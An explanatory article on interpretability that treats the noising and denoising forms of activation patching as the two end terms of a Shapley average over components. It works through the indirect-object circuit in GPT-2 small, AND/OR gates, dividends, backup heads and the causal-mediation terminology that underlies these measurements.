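# Noising and denoising activation patching as the two ends of a Shapley average

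## What do noising and denoising measure, and what is a coalition?

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, one intact and one damaged, copies the output of one internal part from one run into the other, and records how the network's final answer changes. Denoising copies the part's output from the intact run into the damaged one and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising copies it from the damaged run into the intact one and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. The two methods often give different results for the same part. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for crediting the members of a group, averages a member's contribution over every combination of other members that could already be present. Denoising and noising look like the two extreme terms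 of that average, with the part as a member that joins first in denoising and last in noising.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read. A component is any part whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the numbers it outputs on a given input. At the end, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

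### A patching experiment, step by step

The experiment needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this example to study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The corrupted prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Nothing in it favours Mary over John.

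The output score starts from the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", on whichever prompt the model runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that different prompts become comparable:

score = (LD − LD of the corrupted run) / (LD of the clean run − LD of the corrupted run)

The corrupted run then scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. A patched run usually scores between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. For example, overwriting a component that moved the model away from the right answer can raise the score above 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the answer partly because probability can miss such harmful components.

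For denoising, the procedure takes three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one, and record the score.

Noising reverses the roles of the prompts. The researcher stores activations from the corrupted prompt and uses them to overwrite one component during a run on the clean prompt. In both noising and denoising, the model recomputes everything downstream of the patch from the altered residual stream. One clean run and one corrupted run supply the stored activations for every component, so testing 144 heads in both directions takes 290 forward passes per prompt pair (2 to store activations and 288 with patches).

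Write D(i) for the denoising effect of component i and Z(i) for its noising effect:

D(i) = score(corrupted run with i's clean activation) − score(corrupted run)

Z(i) = score(clean run) − score(clean run with i's corrupted activation)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Putting one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it from 0 to 0.7, so D = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Putting the head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers it from 3.5 to 1.4, so Z = 2.1/3.5 = 0.6. Both experiments exchange the same two activations of the same head, but the first does so in the corrupted run and the second in the clean run. The two-direction mean, (D + Z)/2, is 0.4. The direction gap, Z − D, is also 0.4, by coincidence. A positive gap goes with AND-like behaviour and a negative one with OR-like behaviour.

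Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the difference in terms of sufficiency and necessity. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that neither result implies the other and that it is a mistake to treat the two directions as mirror images. The terms are imprecise for graded scores, since a head with D = 0.2 is hardly sufficient to restore the behaviour, but they convey what each experiment holds fixed.

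### Causal mediation and causal tracing

The measurements predate the names "noising" and "denoising". They come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In Judea Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the illness. The aspirin is a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that runs through it is an indirect effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland set out the basic distinctions in 1992, and Pearl gave his definitions in 2001.

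Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one experiment, the prompt is "The nurse said that", the treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", and the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the original prompt but set the neuron to its value on the altered prompt. Researchers can run a network under both treatments and any mixture of them, which they can't do with a patient.

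Meng, Bau and colleagues popularized denoising, under the name causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the internal representation of the subject's name, and then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Random noise has since become less popular as a way to corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that it produces internal states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend using a real alternative prompt instead.

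The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises interpretability research by the mediators that researchers choose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching underlies most methods for finding circuits, the sub-networks responsible for particular behaviours. The usual direction of patching has changed, and noising is now the default for measuring a component's importance in transformers, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

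The change has left the term "natural indirect effect" with two meanings. Pearl's definition holds the treatment at its baseline, so it gives the denoising effect D when the corrupted prompt is the baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term for the noising effect Z and call D the "pure indirect effect".

### The coalition game

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. Each subset S is called a coalition, and v(S) is its value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats many explanation methods as cooperative games, gives the example of a group of employees whose value is the profit they make by working together. The marginal contribution of player i to coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

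To make a game out of patching, let the players be the components. The value v(S) is the output score when the components in S are clean and the others are corrupted. The empty coalition ∅ is then the corrupted run and the full coalition N is the clean run. Denoising adds one component to the empty coalition, and noising removes one from the full coalition:

D(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)

Z(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

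Each patching effect is therefore a single marginal contribution, if the two experiments belong to the same game. Whether they do depends on what the unpatched components do in each run. *Explaining by Removing* describes the same pair for input features, under the names "include individual" and "remove individual", and notes that each puts all its weight on one marginal contribution and so neglects interactions.

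The Shapley value spreads the weight out. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and record how much the value changes when player i arrives. Repeat for all n! possible orders and take the average:

φ(i) = sum over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The bracketed weight is the fraction of orders in which the members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in total. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 and derived it from a short list of requirements. Players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit, a player who never changes a coalition's value gets none, and the credits in a sum of two games are the sums of the credits in each. Denoising and noising effects meet these requirements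 too. The Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which requires the credits of all players to add up to v(N) − v(∅), or 1 on the rescaled score. A full set of D's or Z's need not add up to 1.

A game small enough to write out comes from Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*. Their players are the three channels of one attention head: the query (Q) and the key (K), which together determine where the head attends, and the value channel (V), which determines what it copies from there. Each channel takes its activation from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives eight coalitions, and the value is how far the head's output points towards the right answer. For the query channel the formula becomes

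φ(Q) = 1/3 [v(Q) − v(∅)] + 1/6 [v(QK) − v(K)] + 1/6 [v(QV) − v(V)] + 1/3 [v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The outer terms are the channel's denoising and noising effects, with a weight of one third each.

For n players, the Shapley formula gives each end a weight of 1/n. The weight is 0!(n − 1)!/n! when S is empty and (n − 1)!0!/n! when S contains everyone except i. Counting orders gives the same weight, because a given player arrives first in one order out of n and last in one order out of n. With two components, the ends are the only coalitions, so the Shapley value is exactly the mean of the two directions. With more components, the ends' combined weight is 2/n, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

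| Players | Weight of D | Weight of Z | Both ends together | Everything in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 20% | 80% |
| 144 | 1/144 | 1/144 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The row for ten matches a game in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which reports coalition values over ten heads of GPT-2 small. In that game, an absent head takes its average activation over a set of corrupted sentences. The last row is the game over all 144 of the model's attention heads (12 layers of 12).

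D and Z are the two most heavily weighted terms in the Shapley average, but together they carry only 1.4% of the total weight. Every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Only one coalition is empty and only one contains every player except i, so each of these gets the full 1/n, while the sizes in between split it among many coalitions. With 144 players, a coalition of one other head already weighs only 1/20,592, and the whole sum has 2^143 terms, roughly 10^43. The small combined weight of D and Z does not by itself make the two-direction mean a bad estimate of the Shapley value. If a head's average marginal contribution changed linearly with coalition size, that mean would equal the Shapley value for any number of players.

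### The corrupted activation as a baseline

The Shapley value became a standard tool in machine learning largely through SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions that Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its players are input features, such as the words of a text or the regions of an image. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an absent feature needs a stand-in. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and in practice approximate it by averaging over the absent features or by replacing them with their average values. The stand-in is the baseline against which SHAP measures every contribution.

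In patching, the corrupted activation serves as the baseline. SHAP's baseline is an expectation over a whole dataset, whereas the corrupted activation usually comes from one deliberately chosen contrast. That contrast determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that detect the language. A component whose activation is the same on both prompts has D = 0 and Z = 0, however much the model relies on it.

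### The indirect object task and its heads

The Mary and John sentence belongs to the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which supplies much of the evidence on how far D and Z differ. Every IOI sentence introduces two names, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops just before the recipient. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates. Over more than 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, which on its own kept 87% of the model's logit difference. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

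| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
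| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but push the output against them |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more to the output when the name movers are out of action |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, the repeated name. Much of the circuit works in series. The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to avoid "John", and the S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

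Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had missed no copies, they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They identified eight backup heads using a cut-off of a 2% effect after the knockout, which was a judgement call. These heads vary in behaviour. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers, while 11.2, for instance, attends more to "John" and mainly writes that name.

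Experiments on the circuit use different corrupted prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the three-name corruption for most of their measurements. Its names, Alice, Bob and Charlie, are all different, so the duplicate-token heads have a repetition to detect only in the clean run. Zhang and Nanda change only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Their corrupted prompt still repeats a name, so these heads have a repetition to detect in both runs.

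## Why do the two directions disagree for AND-like and OR-like components?

D and Z can disagree completely with only two components, A and B. Suppose the score is 0 when both are corrupted and 1 when both are clean. An AND gate, an OR gate and a plain sum then differ only in the score when exactly one is clean.

| Game | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | D of A | Z of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
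| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the AND game, restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't change the score because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A in the clean run removes the whole score. In the OR game, restoring A in the corrupted run recovers the whole score, while corrupting A in the clean run doesn't change it because B is still clean. In the sum game, A adds one half whether B is clean or corrupted. B has the same effects as A in all three games.

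This account comes from Heimersheim and Nanda. In their version, A and B feed a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. If C computes A AND B, a researcher patching one component at a time finds only C by denoising but all three by noising. If C computes A OR B, the researcher finds all three by denoising but only C by noising. They suggest that in real transformers, AND structures can be components in series, such as a head that depends on an earlier head, and OR structures can be parallel components, such as backup heads.

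### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda also work through a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" (the list of numbers that represents the word at the input) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when the embeddings of both words are present there. Nothing else in the model matters, and the corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

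Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" to the position where "Peace" should be, but a random word is still there, and the neuron activates only when both words are present. The head and the "Peace" embedding therefore form an AND gate, and each has D = 0 and Z = 1. The neuron has D = 1 because its stored activation comes from a run in which both of its inputs were clean.

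The corrupted prompt partly determines which gate a component resembles. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only one of the two words to find out which component depends on which input. If only "Nobel" changes, "Peace" is present in both runs, and restoring the head's output is enough to bring back "Prize". The head's D rises from 0 to 1 while its Z stays at 1, so the gap between them closes. The same head can therefore be AND-like under one corruption and show no gap under another.

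### More than two components

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) define AND and OR gates for any number of inputs and add an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately. They conclude that both noising and denoising can recover all the inputs of an ADDER gate, but only noising can do so for an AND gate and only denoising for an OR gate. With k components and a total score of 1, the effects are:

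| Game | D of each | Z of each | Sum of all D | Sum of all Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-way AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | k |
| k-way OR | 1 | 0 | k | 0 |
| Sum of k equal parts | 1/k | 1/k | 1 | 1 |

For the AND and OR gates, neither the noising effects nor the denoising effects add up to the score being explained. In an AND gate with ten inputs, the noising effects add up to ten times the score and the denoising effects add up to zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a tenth of the score.

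The IOI circuit shows a milder version of the OR pattern, because other heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers and the eight backup name movers together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head alone. This ratio would be 1 if the effects simply added, and infinite for a perfect OR gate, where removing any one head would do no damage.

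Effects that add up to the total are weak evidence that the components combine by simple addition. Chen and colleagues draw a toy circuit in which a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate feed an ADDER. If each gate supplies half of the score, each AND input has a denoising effect of D = 0 and a noising effect of Z = 1/2, and each OR input has D = 1/2 and Z = 0. The four denoising effects add up to 1, and so do the four noising effects, but no input has the same effect in both directions.

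### Dividends

Few real games are as tidy as these gates, but dividends can break any game into parts. The dividend m(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all members of T are clean. The definition works upwards from single components:

m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅)

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v(∅) − m({i}) − m({j})

For a larger set T, take v(T) − v(∅) and subtract the dividends of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. Adding the dividends back up recovers every coalition value:

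v(S) = v(∅) + sum of m(T) over all non-empty sets T inside S

The economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1963. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), which uses them to explain neural networks, describes each dividend as an AND relationship among the members of T. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of the input words "raining cats and dogs". A model may react to the four words together as a sign of heavy rain, and masking any one of them removes that reaction.

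Both patching effects follow from the formula for v(S). The set {i} has only one non-empty subset, itself, so

D(i) = m({i})

For the noising effect, compare the full coalition with the coalition that lacks i. The value v(N) includes the dividends of all sets, and v(N without i) includes those of all sets that leave i out. The difference is

Z(i) = sum of m(T) over all sets T that contain i

Subtracting D from Z leaves the dividends that i shares with other components:

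Z(i) − D(i) = sum of m(T) over all sets T that contain i and at least one other component

This explains the totals in the table for k components. A k-way AND has a single dividend of 1, which belongs to all k components jointly. Every noising effect includes the full dividend, so it appears k times in their total, while the denoising effects don't include it at all. The Shapley value divides it equally among the components.

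An OR gate looks less natural in this notation. With two components, m({A}) = 1, m({B}) = 1 and m({A, B}) = −1, where the negative dividend corrects for counting the same score twice. With k components, every odd-sized set has a dividend of +1 and every even-sized set has a dividend of −1. Zheng and colleagues add separate OR terms, which contribute in full when any member is present, so a k-way OR needs just one term. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word alone signals a bad verdict. With both kinds of term, the coalition values no longer determine a unique description, because the same output can be split between AND terms and OR terms in many ways, so Zheng and colleagues use a fitting method that searches for the sparsest split.

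The sign of an interaction differs between papers. Gong et al. and Vaidvanathan et al. start from the clean run and define an interaction as the damage from removing components together minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone. For two components, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for OR, the opposite of the signs of m({A, B}).

A curve joins the two ends. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, use it to compute Shapley values for predictions about graphs, such as molecules. Suppose that each component other than i is clean with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected effect of making i clean is then

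g(t) = sum of m(T) × t^(|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain i

because m(T) appears only if all |T| − 1 partners of i are clean. At t = 0 only m({i}) is left, which is D. At t = 1 every term enters in full, which gives Z. The area under the curve between them is the Shapley value. For a k-way AND the curve is t^(k − 1), which climbs from 0 to 1. For a k-way OR it is (1 − t)^(k − 1), which falls from 1 to 0. A plain sum gives a flat line.

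### What a zero gap shows

If both experiments belong to the same game, a nonzero gap means that the component interacts with others, because at least one of its shared dividends must be nonzero. A component with a zero gap may still interact with others, because shared dividends with opposite signs can cancel.

Suppose the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit has a second head that also copies "Nobel", and the neuron needs only one copy. Restoring either head in the corrupted run does nothing, because "Peace" is missing. Corrupting either head in the clean run does nothing, because the other still supplies the copy. Both heads therefore have D = 0 and Z = 0, although corrupting them together destroys the behaviour. Each head shares a dividend of +1 with the "Peace" embedding and a dividend of −1 with the embedding and the other head. Its curve is t − t², which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1 and peaks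 at 1/4 when t = 1/2.

Head 11.2 of GPT-2 small, one of the backup name movers, is a real case of near-perfect cancellation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured D = −0.361 and Z = −0.359, in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. The gap of 0.002 is well within its margin of error. Although D and Z nearly match, the head's effect depends on context. It does modest harm in both measurements, but once the three name movers have been ablated, its noising effect becomes +0.24, so it helps. If we treat all of these measurements as parts of one game, the dividends that 11.2 shares with at least one name mover add up to about −0.60, and those that it shares only with other components add up to about +0.60.

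Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat everything that bypasses a component as a single partner and prove that the gap between noising and denoising equals the interaction between the component and that partner. The gap must be zero if either of them has the same activation in both runs, or if their effects on the output add. These zeros are more reassuring than those caused by cancellation, but the gap alone can't distinguish them. An average over prompts can also be zero because a component may be AND-like on some prompts and OR-like on others.

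### A lossy backup

Backup heads rarely replace everything that was lost. Heimersheim and Nanda describe them as lossy OR gates. If the original component raises the logits by X, the backup makes up for about 0.7X, a figure they take from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated by contributing more to the answer.

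Suppose that in the game, the primary component scores 1 alone, the backup scores 0.7 alone, and the two together score 1. Their shared dividend is 1 − 1 − 0.7 = −0.7.

| Component | D | Z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Backup | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The denoising effects add up to 1.7 and the noising effects to 0.3. The primary accounts for all of the noising total, which is less than a third of the effect it can have alone, and the backup's noising effect is zero. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect on the intact model. Denoising distinguishes the backup in the table from an irrelevant component, which would have D = 0. It doesn't distinguish them when the backup also needs a partner that is corrupted, as with the second "Nobel"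 head.

The table simplifies how real backups work, because it gives the backup only two states. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then took the backup heads their method had identified and froze their outputs at the values from the intact model. The logit difference dropped sharply, so changes in those heads' outputs must have produced much of the compensation.

The 0.7 figure does not hold in general. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that the amount of compensation varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. They explicitly reject a rule such as "70% repaired". They attribute a substantial part of the compensation, possibly 30%, to normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes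 its logits. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so normalization scales up whatever remains. An OR-like gap can therefore arise even when no component acts as a backup.

### Components whose effect changes sign

Rushing and Nanda also found cases of overcorrection, in which ablating a useful head improved the prediction. In the backup game, suppose the backup alone scores 1.2 instead of 0.7. The primary still has D = 1, but its Z is now 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it helps when the backup is corrupted and hurts when the backup is clean. This can't happen in an AND or OR gate, where a component's effect is always 0 or 1.

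Name mover 9.6 has this pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report D = +1.085 and Z = −0.473 for it. Overcorrection by other heads would produce such values, but the values alone don't establish the cause.

The noising effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changes sign the other way, from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 once the name movers have been ablated. The head normally suppresses names that the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation that follows the ablation of the three name movers to 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10. Much of what looks like replacement in this circuit is therefore reduced suppression by these two heads. The backup heads, which had little negative effect before the ablation, compensate instead by starting to contribute.

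The sign of the gap doesn't show whether a component is AND-like or OR-like. The duplicate-token heads and the negative name movers all have positive gaps, which would make them AND-like. The label fits the duplicate-token heads, since each one helps less once an S-inhibition head has been ablated. The negative name movers do less harm after the same ablation. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 shrinks the noising effect of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only the relationship between the duplicate-token heads and the S-inhibition heads fits the AND/OR picture.

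Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how gradual these changes are. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the models' preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, from +1 (clean) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal of the opposite verdict), and measured the effect of later components at each step. Many of these components opposed the right answer in the clean run, opposed it less as the signal weakened, and eventually supported it. One neuron in the Gemma model went from −2.1 to +3.9. Over the range from +1 to −1 the effects were close to a straight line:

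effect = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's effect at λ = 0, and γ is its dependence on the core signal. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and γ was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the effects at two values in between fairly well.

Ahmad and colleagues infer that self-repair has a single explanation: components that seem to switch on after an ablation were already opposing the ablated signal, and the ablation releases them. Rushing and Nanda had judged a single explanation unlikely. The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components or tasks.

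If the core signal is the only partner, with λ = −1 when corrupted and λ = +1 when clean, their formula gives the component D = own − γ and Z = own + γ, so the gap is 2γ. Both gates have own = 1/2, but γ is 1/2 for AND and −1/2 for OR. A plain sum has γ = 0. A component's effect changes sign between the two runs whenever γ is larger in magnitude than own. The AND and OR gates lie on that boundary, where one of the two effects is zero.

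## Are the two experiments ends of the same game?

The dividend formulas require D and Z to come from a single game, in which any set of components can be clean while the rest are corrupted. Such a game exists for one component and everything that bypasses it, and denoising and noising are its two ends. But the two experiments generally come from different games when there are several components that depend on each other's outputs.

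### One component and its bypass

An attention head M reads the residual stream entering its layer and adds its output, h, to that stream. The bypass, r, is the sum of the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. If M is instead an MLP, r is just the stream that M reads. Later layers receive only r + h, so the prompt can affect the score only through r and h.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues write a for the clean prompt, a' for the corrupted prompt and Y for the output. Y(a', M(a)) is then the output on the corrupted prompt with M's clean activation. A game between M and its bypass B has four coalitions, and ordinary patching measures all of them:

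| Run | Output | Bypass | M | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Y(a') | r' | h' | v(∅) |
| Denoising M | Y(a', M(a)) | r' | h | v({M}) |
| Noising M | Y(a, M(a')) | r | h' | v({B}) |
| Clean | Y(a) | r | h | v({M, B}) |

Patching M doesn't change r, because the bypass reaches the stream without going through M. The later layers apply the same function to r + h in all four runs, so "M clean, bypass corrupted" describes exactly one run.

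From these four outputs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define a pure indirect effect (PIE), a natural indirect effect (NIE) and a mediated interaction (INT):

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

PIE equals D and NIE equals Z. Adding INT to PIE cancels two terms and leaves NIE, so INT is Z − D, the direction gap. INT is also the dividend m({M, B}) in this game.

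Since the game has only two players, the two-direction mean is M's exact Shapley value:

φ(M) = (D + Z)/2 = PIE + INT/2

The bypass has a pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), and its Shapley value is PDE + INT/2. The Shapley values of the bypass and M add up to the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, with the interaction split equally between them.

The head in the first worked example has D = 0.2 and Z = 0.6. Noising it leaves a score of 0.4, so PDE = 0.4 and INT = 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The head and the bypass each get half of INT, so the head's Shapley value is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the bypass's is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

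This result holds for one component at a time. Each component has a different bypass and therefore defines a different game, so the Shapley values of several components need not add up to any fixed total. In a k-way AND, for example, every component has D = 0 and Z = 1, and so has a Shapley value of 1/2 in its own game. These values add up to k/2, although the score to be divided is 1.

### The older decomposition and its names

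Epidemiologists worked out this decomposition before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains it with a trial of a stop-smoking programme, where the outcome is a heart attack and the mediator is high blood pressure. The pure direct effect is the difference the programme would make if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would have been without the programme. The total indirect effect is the difference made by changing only blood pressure, from its state without the programme to its state with it, while the programme stays in place. The two effects add up to the programme's total effect.

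*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that a trial can't separate direct from indirect effects when the exposure and the mediator interact, even if it randomises both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the mediator. If a patient joins the programme, we can't observe what their blood pressure would have been without it. Patching avoids this problem because it supplies all four outputs, but we still have to choose where to count the interaction.

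The total effect can be split into the pure direct and total indirect effects, or into the total direct and pure indirect effects. A direct or indirect effect is called "total" when it includes the interaction. Taking the Shapley values of M and its bypass averages the two splits.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl renamed the pure effects "natural", so his natural indirect effect is D. He also proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Z is therefore the negative of his natural indirect effect for the change from clean to corrupted. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of every effect, so D = Z.

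The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later used "natural indirect effect" for Z instead, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow that usage. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) also uses the term this way, and adds it to a pure direct effect to get the total effect.

| Quantity | In patching | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
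| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | D | Pure indirect | Natural indirect | PIE |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | Z | Total indirect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | NIE |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 1 − Z | Pure direct | Natural direct | PDE |
| Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 1 − D | Total direct | Minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change | PDE + INT |

The entries 1 − Z and 1 − D assume the rescaled score, on which the total effect is 1.

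The interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the treatment works. If the proteins are the patched component, then D = 0 and Z = 1, and the Shapley value gives half of the effect to the proteins and half to the route that bypasses them.

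### Two games for several components

With several components, the instruction "make the components in S clean and the others corrupted" becomes ambiguous. A component is cached if the researcher fixes it at a stored activation, and live if it computes its output from whatever inputs now reach it. Extending denoising and noising from single components to sets gives two different games:

| Game | Prompt | Components in S | Components outside S |
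|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising game, v₁(S) | Corrupted | Cached at clean activations | Live |
| Noising game, v₂(S) | Clean | Live | Cached at corrupted activations |

The denoising effect is the empty end of the denoising game, and the noising effect is the full end of the noising game:

D(i) = v₁({i}) − v₁(∅)

Z(i) = v₂(N) − v₂(N without i)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use only the noising game when they patch sets. They split the damage from corrupting a set into the noising effect of each member plus the interactions within every subset of two or more members.

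The two games are identical if no component feeds into another and every route from input to output passes through at least one component. The first condition means that patching some components doesn't change what the others compute, so an unpatched component has its usual clean activation on the clean prompt and its usual corrupted activation on the corrupted prompt. In both games, the components in S therefore output their clean activations and the rest output their corrupted ones. Under the second condition, nothing else affects the score, so v₁(S) = v₂(S) for every S.

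Both conditions hold for a component and its bypass, and also for a 13-player game made up of the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small and the residual stream entering that layer. A head's D and Z are the same in this game as in the two-player game against its bypass. In the two-player game, the head's Shapley value is the mean of D and Z, but in the 13-player game D and Z together carry only 2/13 of the weight, about 15%. The rest goes to coalitions that include some but not all of the other 12 players, which the two-player game leaves out because it merges those players into one.

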